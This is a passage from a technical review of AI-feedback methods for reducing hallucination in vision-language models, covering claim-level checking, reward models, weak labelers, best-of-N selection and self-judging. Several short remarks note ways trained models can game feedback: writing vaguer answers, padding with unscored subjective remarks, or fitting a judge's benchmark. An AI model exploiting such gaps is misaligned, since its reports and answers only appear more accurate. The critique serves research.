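Under both rules, a "no" to which the labeler gave a probability of 51% counts as much as one at 99%. In the earlier version of the paper, Yu and colleagues also tried averaging the probabilities of "yes", which takes the labeler's confidence into account. The results were close to those from counting. With averaging, the student hallucinated in slightly more of its Object HalBench responses (15.3%) but was slightly more accurate on AMBER's questions (81.9% compared with 79.9%).

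### Feedback on parts of an answer

RLAIF-V checks claims one at a time, but the student's training signal doesn't identify which ones the labeler rejected. DPO makes the whole rejected answer less probable relative to the preferred one, including any true sentences in it. Jing and Du's method includes the verdicts on individual claims in the student's training signal.

Jing and Du split each answer into parts of sentences and have ChatGPT extract the facts in each part, sorted into objects, attributes and relations. LLaVA 1.5 then checks each fact against the image. If any fact fails, the part gets a hallucination label for that fact's type. They use these labels to train three reward models, one for each type. The student then trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and receives a penalty at the end of each part that the reward models mark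 as false. In the kitchen caption, "next to a microwave" would bring an object penalty, while a correct phrase would bring none.

They compared this with a single reward model, also trained on AI feedback, that scores whole answers. The student was the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA from 2023.

| Feedback | Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench | Share of mentioned objects that are absent (CHAIR) |
|---|---|---|
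| No reinforcement learning | 67% | 4.8% |
| One reward model for whole answers | 60% | 4.7% |
| Three reward models for parts of answers | 36% | 3.9% |

Whole-answer feedback barely helped, just as holistic scoring barely helped Yu and colleagues' student. Leaving out the object reward model raised the MMHal-Bench rate from 36% to 56%, while leaving out the attribute or relation model raised it to about 45%. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so the small differences mean little, but the gap between 36% and 60% is about 23 answers. The experiment can't separate the benefit of checking single facts from the benefit of showing the student where its mistakes are, because the single reward model did neither.

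### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Jing and Du adapted their check from *FaithScore*, an evaluation measure that Jing, Li and colleagues (2023) had introduced a few months earlier. FaithScore picks out the parts of an answer that describe the image, extracts their facts and checks each one against the image. It needs no reference caption, so it works on any image. But it measures only precision (how much of what the answer says is true), not recall (how much of the image the answer covers). When Jing and Du compared several models, the InstructBLIP models got the best FaithScore and CHAIR results. Jing and Du suspected this was because those models write short answers.

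*Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng et al., 2025) proposed DCScore, a measure that includes recall. A language model splits the student's caption into the smallest pieces of information that make sense on their own, and GPT-4o checks each piece against the image. People split a detailed reference caption in the same way, and a language model finds which of the student's pieces also appear in the reference.

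Let $P$ be the set of pieces in the student's caption, $T$ the true ones among them, $O$ the pieces in the reference, and $Q$ the pieces that appear in both captions. Precision $s_p$ and recall $s_r$ are

$$s_p = \frac{|T|}{|P|}, \qquad s_r = \frac{|Q| + |T \setminus Q|}{|O| + |T \setminus Q|}$$

Here $T \setminus Q$ contains the true pieces that the human-written reference does not mention. Adding them to both the numerator and denominator gives the student credit for them. The two values combine into an F1 score, $2 s_p s_r / (s_p + s_r)$, which is high only if both are high.

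Suppose the reference has ten pieces and the student's caption has six. Five of the six are true, and four of those five match the reference. Precision is 5/6. Recall is 5/11, because the true piece missing from the reference is added to its ten. The F1 score is 0.59. A caption that says only "There is a man" has perfect precision but a recall of 1/10, so its F1 score is 0.18. FaithScore would favour the shorter caption.

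Ye and colleagues compared several measures with human ratings of 500 captions. DCScore had a correlation of 0.66 with the ratings, compared with 0.35 for RLAIF-V's scoring and 0.19 for FaithScore. The ratings were of overall quality, which put measures that check only for false statements at a disadvantage. DCScore also relies on GPT-4o and a human-written reference, which a developer with only a weak judge would not have. Its correlation was still 0.65 when a GPT-4o caption replaced the reference, and 0.55 with a short caption like those in COCO.

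For training, Ye and colleagues developed FeedQuill, which needs no reference. Open vision-language models check the pieces of each answer, and the share they accept measures its precision. Since this alone would favour very short answers, FeedQuill also rewards answers with more pieces. It uses the resulting preferences to train a reward model, then uses that model to train the student with PPO. Ye and colleagues report a 40.5% relative reduction in hallucination on mmHal-V and better detailed captions than GPT-4o's.

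| Method | Purpose | What improves the result | Does coverage count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithScore | evaluation | a larger share of true facts | no |
| RLAIF-V | preference pairs for DPO | fewer rejected claims | no |
| FGAIF | rewards for PPO | fewer parts with false objects, attributes or relations | no |
| DCScore | evaluation | precision and recall together | yes, by comparison with a reference |
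| FeedQuill | preferences for a reward model | a larger share of accepted pieces, and more pieces | yes, through the number of pieces |

The number of pieces only roughly measures recall, because a student can increase it by describing the floor, walls and ceiling while still leaving out the man in the doorway.

### What splitting an answer loses

RLAIF-V's count doesn't include omissions, so neither kitchen caption is penalized for leaving out the refrigerator. A vague claim is also less likely to be wrong than a precise one, since "There is fruit on the table" remains true whatever the color of the banana. Balancing the lengths of the two answers stops the student from writing less, but the student can still write less precisely. This may help explain why RLAIF-V lowered LLaVA 1.5's score on MM-Vet, the test of combined visual skills, in the critic study's comparison.

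Claims can also depend on each other. Because the labeler checks each claim separately, it may accept both "two people" in one sentence and "the three of them" in another. If a picture shows two men, the question "Is the man wearing a hat?" doesn't specify which man the answer meant. A single mistake can also count several times. If the student invents a microwave and then describes its color and position, that makes three false claims, while an invented object with no description makes only one.

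The splitting can go wrong. If the language model overlooks a claim, the labeler never checks it, and if it changes a claim's meaning, the labeler checks something the student never wrote. Negative statements are especially awkward because Yu and colleagues instruct the model to keep words such as "not" in the question. "There is no microwave" may then become "Is there no microwave?", and both "yes" and "no" can mean the microwave is absent.

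RLAIF-V ignores subjective content because its instructions for splitting answers into pieces exclude it, so the model can add any number of subjective remarks without affecting its score. In one of the sample answers that Yu and colleagues publish, their trained 7-billion-parameter model describes people riding on a truck and adds that the scene has "a lively and vibrant vibe". DCScore includes such remarks, and Ye and colleagues calculate one F1 score for all the pieces and another for the descriptive pieces alone, then average the two.

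An answer can also be free of false claims and still not help the user. A student asked what color the banana in the kitchen is could truthfully reply, "There is a banana on the table." Counting false claims would favor this reply over one that gives the right color but also mentions a microwave that isn't there.

Yu and colleagues' own benchmark, RefoMB, shows how far accuracy and helpfulness can differ. GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4V's, using a long written description of each image as a reference. On the test questions, OmniLMM's win rate rose after training from 45.4% to 54.8% on trustworthiness, and from 16.5% to 25.9% overall, when helpfulness also counted. By this measure, its answers became more accurate and more useful, but GPT-4 still usually preferred GPT-4V's.

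## Can a smaller model's feedback improve a larger model?

A smaller model's feedback can improve a larger model, at least for some purposes. A 13-billion-parameter reward model made a 72-billion-parameter model much better at visual chat, and an 8-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of a 78-billion-parameter one by choosing among the larger model's answers. But neither small model relied only on its own ability, since the first had learned from human preferences and the second from answer keys. There is much less evidence that a smaller model's feedback can reduce a larger model's hallucination.

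Feedback can be used to train the student model or to choose among its answers without changing it. In the second method, called best-of-N selection, the student writes N answers to a question, and the user receives the one the judge scores highest. Yu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues mainly tested training, while Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested selection in *VisualPRM*.

| Labeler | Model it helped | Labeler compared with that model | Use | Result |
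|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | LLaVA 1.5 7B | larger and stronger | training | responses with hallucinated objects fell from 54.5% to 10.5% |
| OmniLMM 12B | LLaVA 1.5 7B | larger and stronger | training | the same rate fell from 54.5% to 33.0% in a separate comparison |
| OmniLMM 12B | LLaVA 1.5 13B | slightly smaller, probably stronger | training | hallucination fell |
| LLaVA-Critic 72B | LLaVA-OneVision 72B | same size, trained as a judge | training | visual chat score rose from 51.7 to 70.0 |
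| LLaVA-RLHF reward model, 13B | LLaVA-OneVision 72B | much smaller, trained on human preferences | training | visual chat score rose from 51.7 to 65.2 |
| VisualPRM 8B | InternVL2.5 78B | much smaller, trained to check reasoning | best-of-8 | average reasoning score rose by 5.9 points |

### How a student can pass its labeler

In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B for four rounds on claim-by-claim feedback from LLaVA-NeXT 34B. The 7B model ended with a lower hallucination rate than the 34B model on Object HalBench, though that benchmark has flaws. This was not weak-to-strong generalization, because the 34B model had nearly five times as many parameters and, before this training, was better than the 7B model on every measure below.

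| Measure | Student before training | Student after training | Labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with hallucinated objects | 54.5% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| MHumanEval, answers in which people found hallucinations | 67.1% | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 63.5% | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| MMHal-Bench, score | 1.86 | 2.95 | 3.31 |
| AMBER, accuracy on yes-or-no questions | 73.5% | 76.8% | 81.4% |
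| RefoMB, trustworthiness win rate against GPT-4V | 36.9% | 47.2% | 44.4% |
| RefoMB, overall win rate against GPT-4V | 16.2% | 22.5% | 35.4% |
| MMStar, general ability | 33.3% | 35.4% | 51.6% |

The trained student did better than its labeler on four of the eight measures, all of which concern false statements. Two of these leads are small. On MMHal-Bench, the student hallucinated in 31 of 96 answers and the labeler in 33, and on RefoMB the student led by about three of 99 questions. Its lead on MHumanEval was larger, at 13 of 146 answers.

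The student could outperform its labeler because the benchmark tested the labeler on writing descriptions, while the training used it only to check claims. The labeler, LLaVA-NeXT, might wrongly mention a microwave when describing a kitchen but correctly answer "no" when asked whether there is one. It also had not been trained to reduce its own errors in this way. When OmniLMM was, with itself as the labeler, its error rate on the same benchmark fell from 19.4% to 4.5%.

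On MMStar, a set of 1,500 difficult questions about images, the student gained two points and remained 16 points behind the labeler. DPO shifts probability among answers that the student already writes. If the student misreads a diagram in every sampled answer, the labeler has no correct answer to prefer, even if it can read the diagram correctly. Scoring answers by counting false claims also doesn't reward helpfulness, which may explain why the student stayed so far behind in RefoMB's overall comparison.

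The results by question type fit this explanation. On RefoMB's 261 test questions, the student's trustworthiness win rate rose from 31.0% to 46.0% for questions about the general content of an image, and from 50.0% to 59.8% for questions about details. It rose only from 36.8% to 39.5% for questions that required reasoning about relations. For reasoning about attributes, it fell from 42.2% to 35.9%, but that category has only 32 questions, so the drop amounts to two questions.

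### Does a larger labeler give better feedback?

To test a smaller labeler, Yu and colleagues kept LLaVA 1.5 7B as the student and replaced LLaVA-NeXT 34B with OmniLMM 12B. They compared feedback from both labelers with holistic feedback from LLaVA-NeXT and with GPT-4V's ratings from VLFeedback.

| Source of feedback | Human agreement with the pairs | Student's responses with hallucinated objects | Student's accuracy on AMBER |
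|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.5% | 73.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4V, whole answers | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8% |
| OmniLMM 12B, single claims | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, single claims | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5% |

Feedback from the 12-billion-parameter labeler reduced hallucination almost two thirds as much as feedback from the larger one, but improved results on AMBER only about a quarter as much. If the agreement figures come from about 30 pairs each, they are too close to tell the labelers apart.

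Parameter count may not explain the gap, because the two labelers come from different model families. Skill at yes-or-no questions doesn't explain it either, because OmniLMM does better than LLaVA-NeXT on the ones in AMBER. But claims taken from full answers may cover more kinds of detail than AMBER's questions do.

How Yu and colleagues used the labeler mattered more than its size. Checking claims with the 12-billion-parameter model was far more useful than scoring whole answers with the 34-billion-parameter one. It also did better than GPT-4V's ratings for the same amount of data, but this comparison is less direct because GPT-4V rated answers from many other models.

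*PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared labeler sizes in a more controlled way, with a student that generates images instead of text. The student, Z-Image, received rewards from either the 8- or the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, with the same training data and settings in both runs.

The reward measures how well the vision-language model can predict the prompt from the generated image. If $c$ is the prompt, $I$ the image and $q$ a fixed request to describe the image, the reward is

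$$R(I, c) = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{t=1}^{|c|} \log p(c_t \mid c_{<t}, I, q)$$

Here $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, and $p(c_t \mid c_{<t}, I, q)$ is the probability of token $c_t$ given the earlier tokens, the image and the request. If the prompt describes a red banana, an image of a yellow one makes the word "red" less probable, which lowers the reward. Z-Image generates eight images per prompt, and training favors those with above-average rewards. The vision-language model's bias toward yellow bananas affects the rewards for all eight images, so much of its effect cancels out in the comparison.

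| Result | Untrained Z-Image | With 8B reward model | With 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net advantage over untrained Z-Image on detailed prompts | – | +18.3 points | +26.8 points |
| GenEval, objects, counts, colors and positions | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| DPG-Bench, long prompts | 86.90 | 87.15 | 87.92 |
| TIIFBench, short prompts | 84.91 | 89.08 | 88.50 |
| TIIFBench, long prompts | 83.16 | 87.69 | 88.94 |

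The net advantage is the share of comparisons the trained model won minus the share it lost, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The larger reward model did better on every test except TIIFBench's short prompts.

Some of Qwen3-VL-32B's lead may come from the choice of training data. Liu and colleagues used this model to write the captions that served as training prompts. They recommend using the same model to write the captions and compute the reward, because models describe images differently. Qwen3-VL-32B therefore scored captions in its own style, while the smaller model scored captions in another model's style. The detailed test prompts came from the same source as the training captions.

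Here too, how the model judged the images mattered more than its size. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-32B to score the images directly, it often gave all the images for a prompt the same score. Training on those scores made Z-Image slightly worse, with a net advantage of −3.3 points. Using the 8-billion-parameter model to predict the prompt provided a much better training signal.

### Training a larger student

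Yu and colleagues came close to testing a smaller labeler when they reused the preference pairs from OmniLMM's first round of training. OmniLMM had written and judged the answers itself. Training on these pairs reduced hallucination in LLaVA 1.5 13B, which is slightly larger than OmniLMM 12B. Some of the four models they tested improved more than OmniLMM did.

However, LLaVA 1.5 13B was probably the weaker model, since it belongs to an older family whose 7-billion-parameter version hallucinated far more than OmniLMM. It also learned from OmniLMM's answers, not just its judgements. The result shows that preference data can transfer between models, but it is weak evidence that a less capable model's feedback can improve a more capable one.

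The size gap was much larger in Xiong and colleagues' experiment with LLaVA-OneVision-72B. They used the reward model from LLaVA-RLHF, a project that trained on human preferences. According to the paper that introduced LLaVA-RLHF, *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), its 7- and 13-billion-parameter students both learned from a reward model built on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. If Xiong and colleagues used that one, it had less than a fifth of their student's parameters.

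Xiong and colleagues used the same three-round procedure as for their critics and compared the result with training on feedback from the 72-billion-parameter critic.

| Feedback for LLaVA-OneVision-72B | WildVision-Bench | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | LiveBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 93.5 | 81.5 | 3.61 |
| 13B reward model | 65.2 | 103.2 | 86.2 | 3.67 |
| 72B critic | 70.0 | 104.4 | 88.5 | 3.77 |

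On the three chat benchmarks, the small reward model produced between two thirds and nine tenths as much improvement as the large critic. The difference may overstate the critic's advantage as a judge, because the critic was trained on WildVision-Bench's judging instructions and may have learned which answers score well on that benchmark.

Some of the gain probably came from bringing out ability the student already had. Before training, LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored lower on WildVision-Bench than the 7-billion-parameter version (51.7 against 54.0), although it is the more capable model. A judge that prefers clear, complete answers can help such a model even if the judge cannot solve harder visual problems than the model can. Burns and colleagues explained their results on text models similarly.

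The same reward model raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination benchmark, by 0.82 points, but the 72-billion-parameter student's by only 0.06. The reward model may have been able to detect the smaller student's mistakes but not the larger student's rarer ones. The 72-billion-parameter critic didn't do much better, though, so the labeler's small size may not be the cause. MMHal-Bench is also too small to measure such differences reliably.

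### Choosing among a larger model's answers

Best-of-N selection requires less of the judge than of the model writing the answers. If a large model solves a problem in three of eight attempts, the judge only has to recognise one of the three correct answers. The judge cannot help when all eight attempts are wrong, so the accuracy of best-of-8 cannot exceed the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the eight.

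VisualPRM, the 8-billion-parameter judge in Wang and colleagues' experiment, estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct, then averages these scores. If one solution's three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another's score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the averages are 0.8 and 0.7, so VisualPRM selects the first solution.

The judge's training data required no human labeling of steps. For each step of a sample solution, a model wrote 16 continuations, and the step counted as correct if at least one of them reached the known correct answer. This rule is lenient because a model can recover from a false step or reach the right answer by luck. Wang and colleagues tried a stricter threshold, but it made the judge worse. The dataset contains about two million steps, and only a tenth of them count as incorrect.

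When VisualPRM chose among eight answers, InternVL2.5-78B's average score on seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic rose by 5.9 points. InternVL2.5-8B gained 8.4 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 3.7. Without VisualPRM's training, InternVL2.5-8B brought only marginal gains as a judge, so the ability to check reasoning came largely from the answer keys used in training, which a weak labeler relying only on its own judgement does not have.

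A larger answering model doesn't necessarily benefit less from a given judge. *VRPRM* (2025) presents another model for checking reasoning and reports best-of-8 results for InternVL2.5 models. After its first training stage, the judge raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 13.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 13.9 for the 26-billion and 14.0 for the 38-billion. In the same comparison, VisualPRM raised accuracy by 6.1, 6.4 and 3.8 points, respectively.

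More capable models are also not reliably better at judging single steps. Tu and colleagues compared seven vision-language models on two benchmarks and found almost no correlation between a model's own accuracy and its usefulness as a judge of steps. The correlation was higher when the models judged whole solutions. GPT-4o, the strongest of the seven, was a disappointing judge of both steps and whole solutions, possibly because it rated answers too generously.

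All these results concern problems with known answers. Selection did not improve the models that wrote the solutions, so each new problem still requires eight answers and eight judgements. Selection can, however, add to the benefits of training. Xiong and colleagues used their 7-billion-parameter critic to choose among five answers from the 7-billion-parameter student it had already helped train, and the student's score on LLaVA-Wilder, another chat benchmark, rose from 71.6 to 74.8.

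### Training larger models to reason

InternVL's preference data helped train a larger model to reason, but the data did not contain a smaller model's judgments. According to *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), InternVL2 models wrote the answers, and no model judged them. The 2025 overview by Nguyen and colleagues wrongly describes the InternVL2 models as ranking the answers.

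For questions with known answers, Wang and colleagues paired a solution that reached the correct final answer, as the preferred response, with one that reached a wrong answer, as the rejected response. For other questions, they had the model answer normally, removed the second half of its answer, and had the model complete it without seeing the image. They used the original answer as the preferred response and the version completed without the image as the rejected one. In the kitchen example, a model that can't see the photograph is likely to continue "On the table there is a" with "yellow banana", so the pair teaches the student to rely on the image instead of on what it expects to see.

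This second method assumes that an answer written with the image is better than one completed without it. The assumption doesn't depend on a judge's ability, but it can fail when the original answer is wrong. The preferred answer in these pairs is also 40 tokens longer on average, which could teach the student to write longer answers. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that the method reduced hallucination about as well as RLAIF-V's claim checking while using 57.5% as many tokens.

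The full dataset contains about three million pairs. Training on it with DPO and two additional loss terms raised InternVL2-8B's accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images, from 58.3% to 67.0%, close to the accuracy of InternVL2-76B without this training. The same training also improved the larger model. Neither result shows how much a smaller judge would help, because the correct preferences came from answer keys or from hiding the image.

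*Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), by contrast, reports that preference training with its reward model's judgements significantly improved the reasoning of vision-language models. Model feedback can therefore improve reasoning through training as well as through selection. But *Skywork R1V2* (2025) describes a model trained with both the reward model's preferences and hand-written rules about format, factual consistency and complete reasoning, so the reward model may not account for all of that model's reasoning ability.

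### Missing controls

Neither Yu and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues report the performance gap recovered. For the 72-billion-parameter student, the weak labeler's performance is hard to define because a reward model outputs only a number and has no WildVision-Bench score. The score of a 13-billion-parameter student trained with the same reward model could be used instead.

People could provide correct labels for the ceiling by carefully comparing the large student's own answers. The score of 70.0 with the 72-billion-parameter critic is not a ceiling, because a better labeler might raise the student's score further. Suppose the 13-billion-parameter student scored 55. The large student's 65.2 would then recover 60% of the gap between 55 and a ceiling of 72, but only 29% if the ceiling were 90.

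The data don't fully match either. The reward model and the critic started with the same prompts, but after the first round, each judged new answers from the student trained on its own labels. Having both judge the same fixed set of answers would separate their accuracy from changes in the student.

Xiong and colleagues also didn't report a run in which the 72-billion-parameter student judged its own answers. When the 7-billion-parameter student did so, it scored 66.6 on WildVision-Bench, compared with 64.1 when the 13-billion-parameter reward model was the judge. The larger student might likewise have gained as much from its own judgements as from the smaller model's.

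In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, the reward model and the student differ in size, generation and training data, so the results cannot show how much weaker than the student a reward model can be and still give useful feedback. Work on text models shows how to control some of these differences. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses 3-billion-parameter models to supervise students of 7 and 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. It compares several training methods that all use the weak model as supervisor, and examines how the results change with the difference in ability between supervisor and student.

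## How can a model improve by judging its own answers?

A model that describes an object missing from an image can sometimes find the mistake when asked about that object directly. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from LLaVA-1.5. The model described a clock on a wall that had none, then correctly answered "no" when asked whether there was a clock in the image.

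### The generation-verification gap

The gap between checking a statement and producing a correct one arises partly because a caption's earlier words can make an object that isn't in the image seem probable, while a direct question leaves those words out. Sampling also contributes. If a model gives the microwave a 40% chance, it will mention it in about 40% of sampled captions, but it can still answer "no" when asked whether the microwave is there.

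Chen and colleagues measured the gap in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023. They had it caption 500 COCO images and used COCO's annotations to find the objects it had hallucinated. They then asked the model about each of these objects and deleted the ones it rejected from the captions. The share of captions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the images fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

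The second result implies that the model rejected only about 39% of the objects it had hallucinated and confirmed the rest. Out of 1,000 mentioned objects, 143 were hallucinated, and deleting about 55 of them brings the hallucinated share down to 9.3%.

This test covered only hallucinated objects, so a model that answered "no" to everything would have scored perfectly. A judge must also accept the objects that are there. With these numbers, the model's verdicts would be right more often than its captions only if it wrongly rejected fewer than about 6% of the real objects. A judge used to build preference pairs can be less accurate, since it can be useful as long as it rejects false claims more often than true ones.

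### Searching for better captions

Chen and colleagues use this gap in a training method called OSCAR. It builds captions by Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree adds one sentence to a partial caption. The search repeats four steps:

1. It follows branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, with a preference for sentences the model finds probable.
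2. At the end of a branch, the model writes several possible next sentences, and the search drops near-duplicates.
3. Each new sentence receives a value.
4. The search uses this value to update the values of the sentences that led to it.

The value of a sentence $a$ has two parts:

$$v(a) = p_{\text{no}}(a) + g(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{10}$$

The first part, $p_{\text{no}}(a)$, is the probability that the model answers "no" when asked whether the sentence mentions objects absent from the image. For the second part, the model completes the caption to give $y$, and a program compares the objects in $y$ with COCO's labels. The score $g(y)$ is 1 if every object is in the labels and 0 otherwise. The model also rates the caption's consistency, fluency and redundancy from 0 to 10, which gives $q(y)$.

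Suppose two opening sentences, "The kitchen has several appliances" and "A man stands in the doorway", both get 0.9 for the first part. If the first leads to a caption that falsely mentions a microwave, its value stays at 0.9, but if the second leads to a caption with no false objects and a rating of 8, its value is 1.7. The search can thus avoid a true sentence that tends to lead to a false one. It would not catch the yellow banana, because COCO's labels record only that there is a banana.

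OSCAR pairs the best complete caption with the worst. It also pairs sentences along the best path with their worst alternatives, if their values differ enough. Each round produces 120,000 pairs for DPO.

The object labels come from outside the model. Chen and colleagues tested how much these labels matter by removing parts of the method. The figures are for one round of training on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

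| Feedback | Captions with hallucinated objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.0% |
| Model's check of each sentence | 46.7% |
| Model's check and tree search | 45.6% |
| Reward with COCO labels and tree search | 44.0% |
| All three | 32.0% |

Without the labels, training lowered the rate by only 3.4 percentage points, about a quarter of the 13-point reduction from deleting rejected objects directly. One possible reason is that the model had to judge a whole sentence at a time, which is harder than answering a question about one object. With the labels, training lowered the rate by 17 points. The labels and search alone lowered it by only 5 points, so the model's own check did contribute, but OSCAR's main results don't show what a model can do with self-feedback alone. COCO's labels are also used in the evaluation, which makes the gains harder to interpret.

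### Why a stronger model's captions can hurt

Chen and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to imitate captions from a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which was released in 2025. They compared the result on AMBER with training on LLaVA-1.5-7B's own captions, using 10,000 examples in each case.

| Captions used for training | Mentioned objects that are absent | Responses with hallucinations |
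|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL's | 9.2% | 62.7% |
| LLaVA's own, without selection | 7.5% | 30.6% |
| LLaVA's own, chosen by OSCAR | 4.5% | 15.4% |

The proposed explanation is that the stronger model describes details the student model cannot detect, such as a small glass object in a corner. The student can't connect these words to anything in the image, so it learns to add details by guessing. In one example, it described a mirror, a poster and a blue wall that were not in the image.

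Longer captions probably account for much of the increase in the last column, because a caption that mentions more objects has more chances to include a false one. If errors were independent, the figures would imply about five objects per caption before training on Qwen3-VL's captions and about ten after. But the share of false objects also rose, as did errors on POPE's yes-or-no questions, which caption length doesn't affect.

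The experiment tested whether a model could learn by imitating a stronger model's captions, not by getting feedback from a stronger judge. Yu and colleagues used LLaVA-NeXT to label pairs of answers from LLaVA 1.5. Because LLaVA 1.5 had written both answers in each pair, it did not have to copy details that only LLaVA-NeXT could detect.

### OmniLMM as its own judge

The clearest evidence that a model can improve without a better visual judge comes from OmniLMM 12B, a 2024 model that Yu and colleagues trained on its own judgments of the individual claims in its answers. A text model split the answers into claims, but it could not see the images.

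| Measure | Before | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with hallucinated objects | 19.4% | 4.5% |
| MHumanEval, answers in which people found hallucinations | 52.7% | 35.6% |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 36.5% | 32.3% |
| AMBER, accuracy on yes-or-no questions | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| MMStar, general ability | 39.7% | 40.9% |

The human evaluation makes it unlikely that the improvement comes only from flaws in the automatic measures. The number of answers with hallucinations fell from 77 to 52 out of 146, compared with 67 for GPT-4V. However, 96 of the 146 prompts come from MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4's grading found only four fewer answers with hallucinations. If the human evaluators also found four fewer on those prompts, most of the improvement came from the other 50, which ask for detailed descriptions. That would fit the generation-verification gap, since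 a long description gives a model more opportunities to write something it would reject if asked.

### Choosing answers by what training changed

After training, Yu and colleagues use OmniLMM to choose among its own answers without asking it any questions. They compare how probable each answer is under the trained and the original model. A large increase suggests that an answer resembles those preferred in training. With $d(y)$ again standing for the change in an answer's log-probability, the score is

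$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T}\,d(y)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. Dividing by $T$ reduces a bias towards short answers. Suppose a 40-token answer has a $d$ of −1.0 and a 60-token answer has a $d$ of −1.2. The short answer has the higher total, but the long one has the higher average (−0.020 compared with −0.025) and wins. In a test with 64 answers per prompt from LLaVA 1.5 7B, the totals favored answers 7.7 words shorter than usual, while the averages favored answers 3.9 words longer.

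Choosing the best of 16 answers from the trained OmniLMM lowered the hallucination rate from 35.6% to 29.5% in the human evaluation and from 32.3% to 26.0% on MMHal-Bench. The response-level rate on Object HalBench stayed at 4.5%. The judge's earlier feedback thus remains useful after training, though using it this way requires generating 16 answers for each prompt.

### What other methods take from outside

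"Self-improvement" covers methods that use very different amounts of outside information. CSR relies partly on CLIP, and SIMA takes its prompts from existing instruction data. STIC labels a description written with a careful prompt as preferred over one written from a damaged image or with a misleading prompt, so it doesn't need a judge.

Vision-SR1 has the model describe an image, then answer a question using only that description. If the answer is correct, the description earns a reward. This requires known answers, and the reward is a poor measure of accuracy on details that the question doesn't involve. For example, if the question is about the color of a red banana, a description that gets the color right but invents a microwave would still earn the reward.

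Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency*, use the model's ability to reconstruct its own questions and answers. They first train LLaVA-1.5 to produce a question and answer from an image, and to recover either one from the other. It then writes questions $Q$ and answers $A$ for a million unlabeled images. For each pair, it reconstructs the question as $Q'$ and the answer as $A'$. The consistency score is

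$$S = \sqrt{\text{sim}(Q, Q') \times \text{sim}(A, A')}$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures similarity. If the questions have a similarity of 0.9 and the answers 0.4, the score is 0.6. Deng and colleagues keep the 20% with the highest scores and add them to the original instruction data for retraining.

A consistent answer can still be wrong. If the model sees a red banana and writes "What color is the banana?" and "Yellow", it may reconstruct both perfectly. GPT-4o judged 85.3% of the retained examples and 59.9% of the excluded ones correct, but people found a much smaller gap, 89.0% to 83.0%. Filtering still helped the student, whose score on MM-Vet, the test of combined visual skills, rose from 30.5 to 33.1 with the filtered data but only to 30.7 with all the data.

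In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only to judge answers, using reinforcement learning on 40,000 pairs of them. Matching the label from a person or a GPT model made up 90% of the possible reward, and using the correct format made up the rest. The resulting model, LLaVA-Critic-R1, also became better at answering questions. Its average score rose from 58.6 to 60.7 on perception and general questions, and from 42.1 to 45.8 on image reasoning.

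Rewarding only the format raised the reasoning score to 43.9 but lowered the perception score to 57.4. Learning to reason before answering may therefore explain about half of the reasoning gain, but not the perception gain, which depended on preference labels from outside the model.

| Method | Source of the training signal | Main outside information |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | model's check of sentences and rating of captions | COCO object labels |
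| RLAIF-V 12B | model's verdicts on single claims | text model that splits answers |
| CSR | model's sentence scores and image-text similarity | CLIP |
| SIMA | model's comparison of its own answers | existing instruction data |
| STIC | descriptions made under good and bad conditions | rules for creating the bad conditions, some instruction data |
| Vision-SR1 | correct answers from the description alone | known answers |
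| Triangular consistency | agreement between original and reconstructed text | original instruction data, text-similarity models |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | agreement with preference labels | labels from people and GPT models |

### What happens over successive rounds

As the student improves, it can write better answers for the next round, and it may also judge them better if it is the judge. In practice, most of the improvement comes early. The first six rows below come from Chen and colleagues, who used LLaVA-1.5 models, and the last two from Deng and colleagues. Coverage is the share of AMBER's annotated objects that the student mentions.

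| Student and measure | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR 7B, captions with hallucinated objects | 49.0% | 32.0% | 28.6% | 27.6% |
| OSCAR 7B, coverage | 49.6% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 45.7% |
| OSCAR 7B, MM-Vet | 32.5 | 32.9 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| OSCAR 13B, captions with hallucinated objects | 44.8% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| OSCAR 13B, coverage | 50.9% | 45.8% | 48.7% | 47.6% |
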